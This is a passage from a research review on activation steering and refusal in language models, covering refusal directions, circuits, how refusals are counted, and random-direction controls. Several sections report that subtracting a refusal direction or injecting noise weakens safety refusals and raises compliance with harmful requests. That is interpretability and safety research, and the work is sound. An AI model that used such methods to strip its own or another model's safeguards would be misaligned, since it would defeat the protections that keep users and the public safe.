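Cheng and colleagues give the most detailed account of how adding a steering vector leads to refusal, using Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and added it at one layer to every token of the prompt and the answer. This raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from at most 1 per cent to at least 97 per cent across the three models. Steering in the opposite direction reduced refusals of harmful requests.

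They then looked for the connections inside the model that carry this effect. A connection runs from the output of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP, to the input of a later one. They ran the model with and without steering on the same prompt and partial answer, and looked at the positions where the two runs preferred different next words. For each connection, they estimated how much replacing its unsteered value with its steered one would favour the word the steered run preferred. They ranked the connections by this estimate, built a circuit from the top ones, and steered the model again while holding every other connection at its unsteered value.

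Suppose steering changes a model's most likely first word from "About" to "I", and the score for "I" minus the score for "About" rises from −4 to 6. If the circuit alone brings the difference to 4.5, it recovers (4.5 + 4)/(6 + 4), or 85 per cent, of the effect. Cheng and colleagues required this level of recovery, and about a tenth of the connections were enough. The remaining connections recovered almost nothing by themselves.

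| Model | Connections needed for 85% | Harmless requests refused when steered | With attention scores frozen | With attention values frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 900 of 8,790 | 100% | 97% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13,500 of 124,441 | 97% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16,100 of 195,865 | 98% | 93% | 51% |

The last two columns come from a separate experiment. Before each new word, Cheng and colleagues ran the model without steering on the text so far, saved its attention scores, and forced the steered model to use them. This reduced the effect of steering by an average of only 8.83 per cent across the three models and both steering directions. Freezing the values instead reduced it by 64 per cent. The scores determine which tokens a head takes information from, and the values determine what information it takes, so the vector mainly changes what the heads pass on. The MLPs also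 matter, since removing the vector from their inputs reduced the effect by 45 per cent on average.

The scores may have played a small role partly because every token contained the same vector, so a head picked up some of it wherever it attended. If a researcher steered a single token, that token's score would matter much more, as in Zhu and Zhu's formula. The frozen scores also came from a run on the words the steered model had already written, so a refusal that had begun could still affect them. The 8.83 per cent therefore measures only the vector's direct influence on attention scores.

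For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two other vectors on example responses, one to make example texts more likely and the other to favour one of two contrasting responses. The cosines between the three kinds of vector were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet for any two of their circuits, the larger contained about 90 per cent or more of the smaller. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10 per cent. Much of a steering vector seems irrelevant to its effect. After Cheng and colleagues set 84 per cent of the entries in Gemma's difference-of-means vector to zero, steering with it still made the model refuse 99.5 per cent of harmless requests. The three vectors also shared more of their most important entries than would be expected by chance.

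These results explain how vectors that look quite different can have the same effect on refusals, but they are much weaker evidence of how a model refuses without steering. Every circuit comes from comparing steered and unsteered runs on one prompt, and covers only the steered layer and those after it. In an ordinary refusal, the model responds to the words of a harmful request, and may depend heavily on attention scores to find the words that matter. To test whether ordinary refusals use the same pathways, a researcher could compare harmful and harmless requests without steering, find the connections responsible for the difference, and check whether they match the steering circuit. Cheng and colleagues also tested only one layer per model, which they name as a limitation.

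### Where the vector comes from

Researchers also choose which activations to build the vector from, separately from where to add it. Cheng and colleagues built theirs from activations at a single token after the request, which was the last token of the prompt in Gemma, the fourth from the end in Llama and the eighth from the end in Qwen.

Ye and colleagues tested how much the choice of text and token position matters when building steering vectors for 20 target behaviours, including refusal. For refusal, they used a prompt telling the model to refuse every question, the same prompt followed by a refusing answer, or the refusing answer alone. They took either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B-IT refused 80 ordinary questions when steered with difference-of-means vectors.

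| Text behind the vector | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 53.7% | 5.0% |
| Prompt and answer | 3.7% | 47.5% |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 42.5% |

The model, questions and steering method were the same throughout, so a researcher who had tried only the last token of the prompt and answer might have concluded that the model has no usable refusal direction.

Averaged over all behaviours and three models, the last token of the prompt worked best, with a success rate of 47.6 per cent, against 19.8 per cent for the average over the answer. Ye and colleagues infer that activations from just before the model produces a behaviour are more useful than those from text already showing it. The refusal figures fit this only loosely, because the answer alone gave the best result in the table. When the vector was instead computed from the main direction of variation among the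 differences, the prompt's last token did better, by 63.7 to 40.0 per cent. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they are the best over many layers and strengths on the questions used for scoring. The overall advantage of the prompt's last token remained when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions.

Their refusal vector also differs from the one Cheng and colleagues used because it comes from an instruction to refuse every request, harmful or not.

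### Counting refusals

The simplest way to count refusals is to search the responses for set phrases. Cheng and colleagues used a list of twelve phrases for harmless requests, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". This method is quick and anyone can reproduce it, but it would count "I can't recommend this recipe enough" as a refusal and miss "That would be unwise, so let's talk about something else."

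For harmful requests, they used LlamaGuard 2, a model that checks whether a response contains unsafe content, because a response can avoid all twelve phrases and still give no harmful help. Zhu and Zhu also used a model as a judge, and instructed it that a disclaimer does not make a harmful answer safe. They count both refusals and harmless replies as safe, which is sensible for measuring safety but does not give a refusal rate. If steering made a model misunderstand harmful requests and give harmless, unrelated replies, the safety score would rise even if the model never refused.

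Partial answers, such as one that declines to name a dose but explains everything else, are hard to classify when a method has only two categories. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by giving partial answers their own category. Otherwise, the researcher has to decide how to classify them before seeing the results.

Judges also make mistakes. Ye and colleagues compared their judge with independent labels on 400 outputs and found 87 per cent agreement overall, but only 82 per cent on refusals. Suppose a judge mislabels 18 per cent of refusals and 18 per cent of answers, and steering raises the true refusal rate from 4 to 61 per cent. The measured rate would rise only from about 21 to 57 per cent, so a 57-point effect would look like 36 points. If the judge makes different mistakes on steered text, the results can also show an effect where there is none. When Ye and colleagues rescored their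 outputs with a second, more lenient judge, the average success rate for Llama with the prompt's last token as the source rose from 34 to 80 per cent. The average over the answer remained the weakest source for every model, so its last-place ranking was much more reliable than the absolute rates.

### Text that is neither an answer nor a refusal

Strong steering can produce unintelligible text such as "cannot cannot cannot". Ye and colleagues count this as a failure to refuse, and Zhu and Zhu's judge does not count such text as safe. A test that uses a list of refusal phrases would count it as an answer unless the text contained a listed phrase, and a judge that looks only for unsafe content would probably call it safe.

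Suppose a steered model gives 100 responses to harmless requests, of which 48 are clear refusals, 32 are clear answers and 20 are incoherent. Eight of the incoherent ones contain "I cannot". Without steering, the same model gives 4 refusals and 96 answers.

| Treatment of the 20 incoherent responses | Refusal rate | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Count all as refusals | 68/100 = 68% | 64 points |
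| Count none as refusals | 48/100 = 48% | 44 points |
| Leave them out | 48/80 = 60% | 56 points |
| Count those with a listed phrase | 56/100 = 56% | 52 points |

The choice can also change which setting looks best. If a lower strength gives 55 refusals, 45 answers and no incoherent text, the higher strength does better by 13 points under the first rule and worse by 7 under the second. Leaving out incoherent responses may also bias the result, because it removes the prompts on which steering did the most damage, and the other 80 may not be typical.

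Counting incoherent text as non-refusal is cautious when a study claims that steering increases refusals. It exaggerates the effect when the study claims that steering reduces them, because garbled replies to harmful requests lower the refusal count. Reporting refusals, answers and incoherent responses separately lets readers decide how to count the incoherent ones.

How the model picks each token also affects the refusal count. With greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used greedy decoding so that only the steering strength could explain a difference between outputs. It also included a run at strength zero to detect any change in the software or the model's weights since the original responses. But greedy decoding can hide a large shift in probabilities. If steering raises the probability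 of beginning with "Sorry" from 5 to 40 per cent while "About" falls from 90 to 55, the model still begins with "About" and the count doesn't change. Sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, would reveal the shift, but it needs several responses per prompt to separate the effect of steering from chance.

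## What adding a refusal direction should change

If later layers use a direction to start a refusal, adding that direction should have different effects on requests the model already refuses and requests it would normally answer. A researcher who writes down the expected effects before the experiment can't treat every change as a success afterwards.

### Predictions for three kinds of request

| Request | Example | Refusals without steering | Refusals after the addition |
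|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmless | How to boil an egg | Near 0% | Rise, given enough strength |
| Borderline | How to kill a program that has frozen | In between | Rise, and at lower strengths |
| Plainly harmful | How to break into a neighbour's house | Near 100% | Barely move |

The refusal rate on harmful requests is already close to its maximum, so adding the direction can barely raise it. If the rate clearly falls, steering could have garbled the text so that the judge no longer recognises the refusals.

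Borderline requests should move first because they start closest to the tipping point. Suppose the addition raises the log-odds of refusal, log(P / (1 − P)), by the same amount for every request:

| Log-odds added | Harmless | Borderline | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 40% | 98% |
| 2 | 7% | 83% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 36% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 80% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The smallest addition raises the refusal rate by 43 percentage points for borderline requests but only 6 for harmless ones. At the largest addition, the total increase is greater for harmless requests because their refusal rate started lower. Real models need not follow this formula, but it shows how testing a weak addition only on harmless requests could miss an effect that borderline requests would reveal.

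The effect should also grow with steering strength, at least until the text breaks down, and it should appear on prompts that weren't used to estimate or choose the vector. The steered model should otherwise write fluently and keep its unrelated abilities, because a vector that damages the whole computation might raise the refusal count for reasons that have nothing to do with refusal. These predictions follow from both the claim of influence and the claim of mediation, so confirming them can't show that ordinary refusals pass through the direction.

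### The founding experiment

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction in the harmless row on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier changed multiple-choice answers with a refusal vector, but Arditi and colleagues report that it did not change longer text.

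For each model, they averaged the activations from 128 harmful instructions and from 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages, separately for every layer and every template token after the instruction. They used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose one of these vectors. Then they added the chosen vector, without rescaling it, to the activations of every token at the layer it came from. They tested this on 100 new harmless instructions and counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I cannot".

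Adding the refusal direction typically made the models refuse harmless instructions they would otherwise answer. Asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally began a list with flexibility and strength. With the direction added, it refused, responding that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful" and that the poses might strain the body. It also refused to list present continuous verbs, on the grounds that this would be illegal and unethical. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

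With 100 prompts, the standard error of a refusal rate is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain a shift this large. The experiment leaves other predictions untested. It used one strength per model, so it can't show whether the effect grows with strength. Arditi and colleagues also filtered their validation and test prompts, dropping harmless ones that the model leaned towards refusing and harmful ones that it leaned towards answering, which must have left few borderline requests. They measured fluency and general ability only under interventions that weaken refusals.

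### A vector chosen for its effect

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, which gives 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues ranked them by how much removing each one weakened refusals on the harmful validation prompts, and set three conditions. The vector had to come from the first 80 per cent of the layers, to exclude vectors that only affect the opening words of a refusal. Removing it had to leave the model's next-word probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Adding it had to make the average log-odds of a refusal, judged by the first word of the answer, positive on the 32 harmless validation prompts.

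Every vector in the main test had therefore already pushed harmless prompts towards refusal. The vectors' success on 100 new instructions shows that the effect generalises beyond the 32 prompts used to choose them. It is much weaker evidence that the average difference between harmful and harmless activations drives refusal. If only five of the 160 candidates could induce refusals, the search would pick one of those five, and the final result would look the same as if all 160 could.

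The chosen vectors also met the condition by very different margins. After the addition, the average log-odds was 7.68 in Llama 3 8B, equivalent to a probability above 99.9 per cent, and 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, or about 53 per cent.

How much the selection matters depends on the claim. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof, and searching for the best candidate is a good way to prove that one exists. The search succeeded in all 13 models, which is informative because it could have failed in some. To learn whether directions that separate harmful from harmless requests generally influence refusal, a researcher has to choose the vector without looking at refusals. Son and colleagues came closer to this by steering at the layer where their knowledge and safety directions agreed most. They didn't use the refusal rate to choose that layer, yet the rate generally rose when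 they added either direction.

### Later tests of the predictions

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports the expected result for harmful requests. The paper uses "abstention" to mean withholding an answer because a question is ambiguous, lies beyond the model's knowledge or is harmful. Qwen3-4B abstained on every harmful test request both before and after steering. Adding the same direction at some middle layers raised abstention on the matched harmless requests. Testing only the harmful requests would therefore have missed the vector's effect.

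Choosing different test prompts avoids this ceiling. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used 200 prompts in four equal groups: harmful ones that the unsteered model refused, harmful ones it answered, harmless ones it refused and harmless ones it answered. The refusal rate therefore started at 50 per cent for both harmful and harmless prompts and could rise or fall. Both rates climbed towards 100 per cent as steering strength increased. But each rate combines prompts the model originally refused with prompts it originally answered, so neither shows whether borderline requests moved first.

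The way researchers pair their examples also changes the result. Itai and colleagues built most of their directions from pairs that shared a template, such as "Write a tutorial on how to...", and differed only in the part that called for abstention. These directions had larger effects than directions of the same length built from separately collected sets of requests. Separately collected sets may also differ in style and topic, and those differences would account for part of a vector's length without affecting abstention. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful and harmless instructions from separate collections, so their vectors probably include some of these differences.

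The prediction about fluency holds only at some layers. In Itai and colleagues' experiment, steering early layers often made the text collapse into repetition, and they left those layers out of the analysis. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) found that the text broke at late layers instead. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, adding up to twice the natural gap between harmful and neutral prompts broke no outputs at layer 20, but adding 1.5 times the gap at layer 31 broke all of them. The effect on unrelated abilities has been tested less directly. Zhu and Zhu, for example, accepted only settings that preserved most of a model's score on a general test, so the preserved score can't count as a finding.

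### Strength and model family

Son and colleagues' steering worked best in Llama and worst in Gemma. They tested models with extra training in both knowledge and safety refusals, and added vectors of length 1 at strengths up to 20. In Llama and Qwen, refusals rose almost steadily over the whole range, which matches the prediction about strength.

The weak result in Gemma could mean that Gemma's refusals depend less on these directions, or that the push was too small. Khindkar and Povarova measured a natural gap of 146 units between harmful and neutral prompts along the harmful direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT at layer 20. A push of 20 covers about a seventh of that distance. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which also steered with vectors of length 1, used a strength of 100 in the same Gemma model and only 2.5 in Llama 3 8B. The layers and training differ between these experiments,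 so the comparison is rough, but a strength of 20 is probably a large push in Llama and a small one in Gemma. Expressing strength as a fraction of each model's natural gap would show how much of the difference between the model families remains.

### Many directions and one control

Arditi and colleagues searched for one effective vector per model and did not claim it was the only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* estimated 11 directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT, for refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and other requests. Most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. The safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for incomplete or impossible requests. Even so, adding any of the 11 raised refusals in much the same way.

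Some of this similarity may come from the method, because ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the average activation is (2, 0, 0) for hate speech, (0, 2, 0) for incomplete questions and (0, 0, 2) for harmless prompts. The averages for the two kinds of refused prompt have a cosine of 0, but subtracting the harmless average gives (2, 0, −2) and (0, 2, −2), whose cosine is 4/8 = 0.5. Adding either vector moves an activation away from the harmless prompts. If a model refused whenever a prompt stopped looking like an ordinary harmless one, both vectors would cause refusals.

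This can't be the whole explanation. Son and colleagues used separate sets of matched partners for knowledge and safety refusals, and the cosine similarity between the two directions was still at least 0.70. Itai and colleagues also used separate pairs for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm, and found that the direction for one cause of abstention affected abstention for the other causes.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) trained sets of vectors to control refusal. The vectors in each set were at right angles to one another, and every mixture of them with non-negative weights also had to control refusal. These mixtures form a cone. With two vectors b₁ and b₂, the cone contains b₁, b₂ and everything between them, such as b₁ + b₂, but not b₁ − b₂. The paper reports cones of up to five dimensions in every model it covered, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.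 Training a vector to control refusal selects for that outcome even more strongly than choosing the best of 160 candidates does. The cones therefore show that many directions in a model can control refusal, but not how many of them the model uses when it processes an ordinary harmful request.

Many effective directions are also compatible with a single control. Suppose the later layers depend on only one number from an activation, its projection on some direction g, and the model refuses when that number is high. Adding a vector of length 1 then raises the number by the vector's cosine with g. Five vectors at right angles to one another can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with g, so each would induce refusals at a little over twice the strength required with g itself. An activation in Gemma-2-9B-IT has 3,584 numbers, so a random vector's cosine with g is typically about 1/√3584, or 0.017,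 and may be positive or negative. If it is positive, inducing refusals with that vector would take about 60 times the strength required with g.

A single control would explain why 11 different directions have similar effects on the refusal rate, and why Cheng and colleagues' three vectors worked through mostly the same connections despite their low cosine similarities. Researchers can test this explanation by removing one of the five vectors, which should take away only a fifth of the natural signal if that signal lies along g. If removing any one of them stopped most refusals, a single number would not be enough to explain the result.

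### Refusals on instruction

Steering that works on refusals of harmful requests may not work for every other reason a model refuses. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless requests that a model had been told to decline. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it. Adding directions should improve control until that number is reached, then make little difference.

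They built sets of one, two, three and five directions for each kind of refusal, using 200 pairs of examples and three standard methods. They tested these sets in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and counted a response as a success only if it was coherent.

One direction was enough for safety refusals, and using more barely improved the result. Three methods each produced a different direction, and these worked about equally well, except that one was less effective in Llama. For instructed refusals, even five directions were not enough. The failure was mostly in suppression, which had little effect in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. An experiment that only added directions could have missed this difference between the two kinds of refusal.

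That difference may also come from where in the text Wang and colleagues took the activations. They built the safety directions from activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, but the instructed ones from activations at the end of finished answers. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, Ye and colleagues' difference-of-means refusal vector worked far better when it came from the end of a prompt than from the end of a prompt and answer, so five directions from the end of the prompt might have done better here too.

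A different result from the same experiments avoids this problem because it uses only the safety directions. Suppressing them reduced ordinary safety refusals but had little effect when the model was instructed to refuse every request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* similarly reports that many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests persisted when a safety direction was suppressed. Both results resemble the OR model. In the first, the second signal would be the instruction to refuse. Wang and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, so the separation may be weaker or stronger in others.

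### How the model words an induced refusal

Knowledge and safety refusals overlap more than this, and much of the remaining difference seems to concern the reason the model gives. Son and colleagues split each of their two directions into a shared part, along the line midway between them, and a remainder. Each direction had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on that line. These figures follow from the cosine between the two directions, so they are not new evidence of a shared mechanism. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine of c each have a projection of √((1 + c)/2) on the line midway between them. That is 0.94 when c is 0.75, and still 0.71 when the directions are at right angles and share nothing.

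When Son and colleagues translated the directions at the final layer into word scores, the shared part gave high scores to words such as "sorry" and "regret" and a low score to "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words about availability, such as "presently", from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". In sample responses, adding the knowledge remainder increased talk of uncertainty, and adding the safety remainder increased talk of safety. Son and colleagues propose that a model selects refusal first and then selects the grounds in its last layers. The sample responses fit this account, but they do not show how often the wording changes this way.

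Khindkar and Povarova tested whether activating features linked to refused requests makes Gemma-2-9B-IT refuse ordinary questions. They studied two kinds of request that the model declines: harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" For each kind, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the 250 features whose activity rose most above its level on neutral questions. They then held those features at their usual level for that kind of request and asked the model 50 ordinary questions. The harm features caused 8 refusals and the self-reference features caused 7. Random sets of features that produced a disturbance of the same size caused none in 150 trials.

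Eight refusals in 50 is 16 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 29 per cent, so the difference between 8 and 7 is well within sampling error. The wording of the refusals differed more clearly. With the harm features active, the model declined to explain how to learn Spanish because doing so was "potentially dangerous". With the self-reference features active, it replied that a language model can't personally learn a language. Both refusal rates are far below the near-total refusal that Cheng and colleagues produced in other models, but holding selected features at fixed levels is a different intervention from adding a whole direction.

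In a separate experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the whole harm direction to ten questions about the model itself, which the model already declined, and counted words and phrases about harm or prohibition. They also added the whole self-reference direction to ten harmful requests and counted phrases such as "as an AI". A strength of 1 equals the natural gap between the relevant prompts and neutral ones.

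| Strength | Harm phrases per 100 tokens, harm direction added | Self-reference phrases per 100 tokens, self-reference direction added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 7.11 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 10.37 | 2.75 |

Random directions of the same size left the rate of harm phrases between 1.13 and 2.16. The refusal rate on the questions about the model stayed above 80 per cent throughout, so counting refusals would have missed the effect on the model's wording. However, the list of harm phrases includes "I cannot provide", and about a third of the responses to these questions were deflections without steering. Some of the increase in harm phrases may therefore come from the model replacing deflections with firmer refusals.

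The wording of refusals also hints at what Arditi and colleagues' vector represents. The model's refusal to discuss yoga mentions danger, as one would expect if the direction separates harmful from harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues found that the same direction already separates these requests in base models, which haven't had chat training and don't refuse harmful requests. Chat training may have connected an existing representation of harm to refusal, which is one reason to treat harmfulness as a possibly separate feature. Arditi and colleagues say that the direction's meaning is unclear and that "harm" or "danger" might describe it as well as "refusal" does.

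### What "a single direction" means

The phrase "the refusal direction" is accurate in that a single vector can control refusals. In each of 13 models, one vector was enough to make the model refuse harmless requests, and Wang and colleagues found that one was also enough for safety refusals in two further models. But the phrase is misleading if it is taken to mean that only one such vector exists, because several quite different vectors can produce the same rise in refusals. It also doesn't cover every cause of refusal, since a model instructed to decline can keep refusing when the safety direction no longer has any effect. A better description of the result is "a direction sufficient to induce refusals at this layer and strength".

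## Refusal changes that any disturbance can cause

Comparing a steered model with the same model unsteered mixes two effects. The added vector pushes activations in a particular direction, and it also disturbs the computation, as any push of that size might. Suppose a model normally refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and refuses 78 when a researcher adds a direction for some other concept. The steering effect is −12 points. If random vectors of the same length lower refusals to 80 on average, then 10 of those 12 points have nothing to do with the concept. A better comparison is therefore

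specific effect = refusal rate with the target direction − refusal rate with a control direction

where the target is the direction under test, and the researcher adds the control at the same layer and tokens.

Disturbance can also hide part of an effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards and away from social events. At one strength, a random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.58 percentage points compared with no steering. Adding the target direction put the measure 23.70 points above the random direction's result, and subtracting it put the measure 17.78 points below. Compared with no steering, the rise was only 17.12 points and the fall was 24.36, so without the random direction as a baseline, the model would have looked easier to steer away from social events than towards them.

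### Random directions and harmful requests

Disturbing a model's activations can change its refusals even when the direction is random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, report that random directions raised models' compliance with harmful requests from 0 per cent to between 1 and 13 per cent, depending on the model and prompt. These figures are revised from the paper's first version, which gave 2 to 27 per cent. Directions from sparse autoencoders, many of them for innocuous concepts, had a similar effect. The autoencoder directions that ended refusals had cosines close to zero with a known refusal direction, so accidental overlap with that direction is unlikely to explain the result.

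Earlier reports gave a different impression. Turner and colleagues observed in 2023 that adding a random vector about as long as a working steering vector mostly changed only the wording of the model's text, if it changed anything. A later search for influential directions had the same result.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a random vector can rephrase most refusals while ending only a few. If it ends 1 per cent of them, a researcher who reads 20 steered responses has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no compliance. The effect of a random vector also depends on which outcome the researcher measures. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) added a vector that switches a Qwen model from English to Chinese, which made the output 99.4 per cent Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for random vectors of the same length. A random vector is unlikely to produce all the changes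 needed to write Chinese, but it could disrupt a refusal in many ways.

The size of the steering vector probably explains more of the disagreement. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of activation space, separated by sharp boundaries, where small changes barely affect the output. Adding a vector that keeps the activation inside its region might only rephrase a refusal, while a slightly longer vector might push the activation across a boundary and end the refusal. Activations from different prompts would lie at different distances from a boundary, which fits Korznikov and colleagues' observation that a direction that ended one refusal often failed to end others.

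*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found a similar dependence on the size of the push for questions that a model cannot answer, most of them about events after its training. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing along three random directions left the pattern of refusals and answers unchanged when the push was no longer than the activation. With a longer push, one of the three directions made some refusals collapse.

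Korznikov and colleagues' compliance rates also varied with the model and layer. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, found that random planes had little or no effect on refusals in five of six models. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts, so "a random vector of similar size" can describe very different disturbances. In preliminary tests for *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), the most influential directions changed the model's predictions up to about 70 times as much as the least influential ones.

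### Ending refusals and causing them

Disturbance seems to end refusals of harmful requests more readily than it causes refusals of harmless ones. Besides Korznikov and colleagues' result, Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, report that random noise in the activations raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27 per cent in most of the models they tested. Unlike a fixed direction, their noise changes from one activation to the next. By contrast, Khindkar and Povarova's random feature sets caused no refusals of ordinary questions in Gemma. Itai and colleagues saw no clear, systematic change in abstention with random directions, although they generated each response only once.

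One possible reason is that a refusal requires several signals at once, as in the AND model. Suppose it requires three, and a disturbance has an independent 10 per cent chance of flipping each one. A harmful request that activates all three still gets a refusal with probability 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, so the disturbance ends about 27 per cent of refusals. A harmless request that activates none gets a refusal only if all three flip, and the probability of that is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent.

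If any one of the three signals were enough, as in the OR model, the figures would be reversed, and disturbance would cause far more refusals than it ended. So the asymmetry depends on how a model produces a particular kind of refusal. Kazei's results suggest that, for factual questions, it may differ between models. Earlier research on Gemma 2 found that the model declines such questions by default, unless features for a recognised person or thing suppress the refusal. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B tries to answer by default. Damaging the recognition signal in Gemma should then cause refusals. Random directions did turn 3 to 20 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's wrong answers into refusals, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for the real direction. Kazei used only two random directions in this test, so the results may fit this explanation by coincidence.

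Random directions lower refusals more often than they raise them, so a rise is stronger evidence than a fall that the model uses a direction for refusal. Suppose 20 per cent of random directions lower refusals of harmful requests by at least 10 points, but only 2 per cent raise refusals of harmless requests by that much. Suppose also that a direction the model uses for refusal has a 60 per cent chance of causing such a fall when subtracted, and the same chance of causing such a rise when added. A fall that large is then three times as likely from this direction as from a random one, and a rise that large is 30 times as likely. After the fall, a researcher who initially thought the direction equally likely to be either kind should be 75 per cent confident that the model uses it for refusal. After the rise, the researcher should be 97 per cent confident.

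A drop in refusals of harmful requests therefore needs stronger controls than a rise in refusals of harmless ones. Even the rise is only evidence against the explanation that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, and it would be weaker evidence in a model that refuses by default than in this example.

### What each control excludes

No single control covers every way in which a disturbance could change refusals.

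| Control | How it works | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Draw every entry at random, then rescale | Any push of this size changes refusals |
| Random direction with natural covariance | Subtract two random points drawn to vary as real activations do | Any push along the lines where activations normally vary changes refusals |
| Shuffled labels | Recompute the direction from the same examples with "harmful" and "harmless" assigned at random | The examples or the method, and not the labels, produce the effect |
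| Unrelated concept | Add a direction for something like Portuguese text | Any meaningful direction changes refusals |
| Reversed sign | Subtract the target direction | The push matters, but not which way it points |
| Unrelated tasks | Give the steered model arithmetic or general knowledge questions | Refusals change because the model is broadly damaged |

**Random directions** of equal length are the usual control, but they are often too weak a comparison. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an ordinary random vector doesn't reflect this pattern. The pattern is described by covariance, which measures how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that random directions with the covariance of real activations changed GPT-2 small's predictions more than ordinary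 random directions did. They built each direction by subtracting one random point from another. An older method, also used in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), pushed the current activation towards a random point. That push also subtracts the current activation, which has a large effect by itself.

A researcher can also build a random direction from real activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim paired 60 activations at random, averaged the 30 differences and rescaled the result. They built their concept directions the same way, except that the paired texts differed in something specific, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They regard the random differences as their strictest control.

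**Shuffled labels** can produce a direction close to the target, even though this control seems stricter still because it uses the same examples as the target. Suppose four pairs of harmful and harmless requests have activation differences of (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), so the target direction is their average, (3, 0). Swapping the labels in the last pair turns its difference into (−3, 1), and the new average is (1.5, 0.5). Its cosine with the target is 0.95, so after rescaling it is almost the same intervention. Swapping the labels in the second pair as well gives (0, 1), which is at right angles to the target.

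Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured this problem using a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with false claims. They give an approximation for the typical size of the cosine between a shuffled direction and the target:

typical cosine ≈ typical projection of a pair's difference on the target / typical length of a pair's difference

In the example, this is 3/√10, or 0.95. In their experiment it was 0.61, close to the 0.58 they measured. Adding more pairs does not solve the problem, because the researcher rescales the shuffled average after the extra pairs shorten it.

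Luo and colleagues compared the target direction with 320 control directions of each of three kinds. Instead of giving them all the same length, they adjusted each control's strength until it changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the target did, measured by KL divergence. For small pushes, KL divergence grows with the square of the strength, so a control that produces 0.025 at strength 1 needs a strength of about 2 to match a target that produces 0.1. The target raised the model's preference for the intended answers by 4.23 on their scale.

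| Control directions | Effect that 5% of them exceed | Controls that beat the target | Cosine with target of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the eight main lines of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The ordinary random directions had 26.5 per cent of the target's effect on average, so comparing the target only with an unsteered baseline would have overstated its specific effect. All four shuffled-label directions with larger effects than the target had cosines of at least 0.80 with it. Their larger effects are therefore poor evidence that the labels are irrelevant, and researchers who shuffle labels should report the cosines. They should also report each shuffled direction's effect separately, because some will point towards the target and others away from it, so large effects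 can cancel out in the average.

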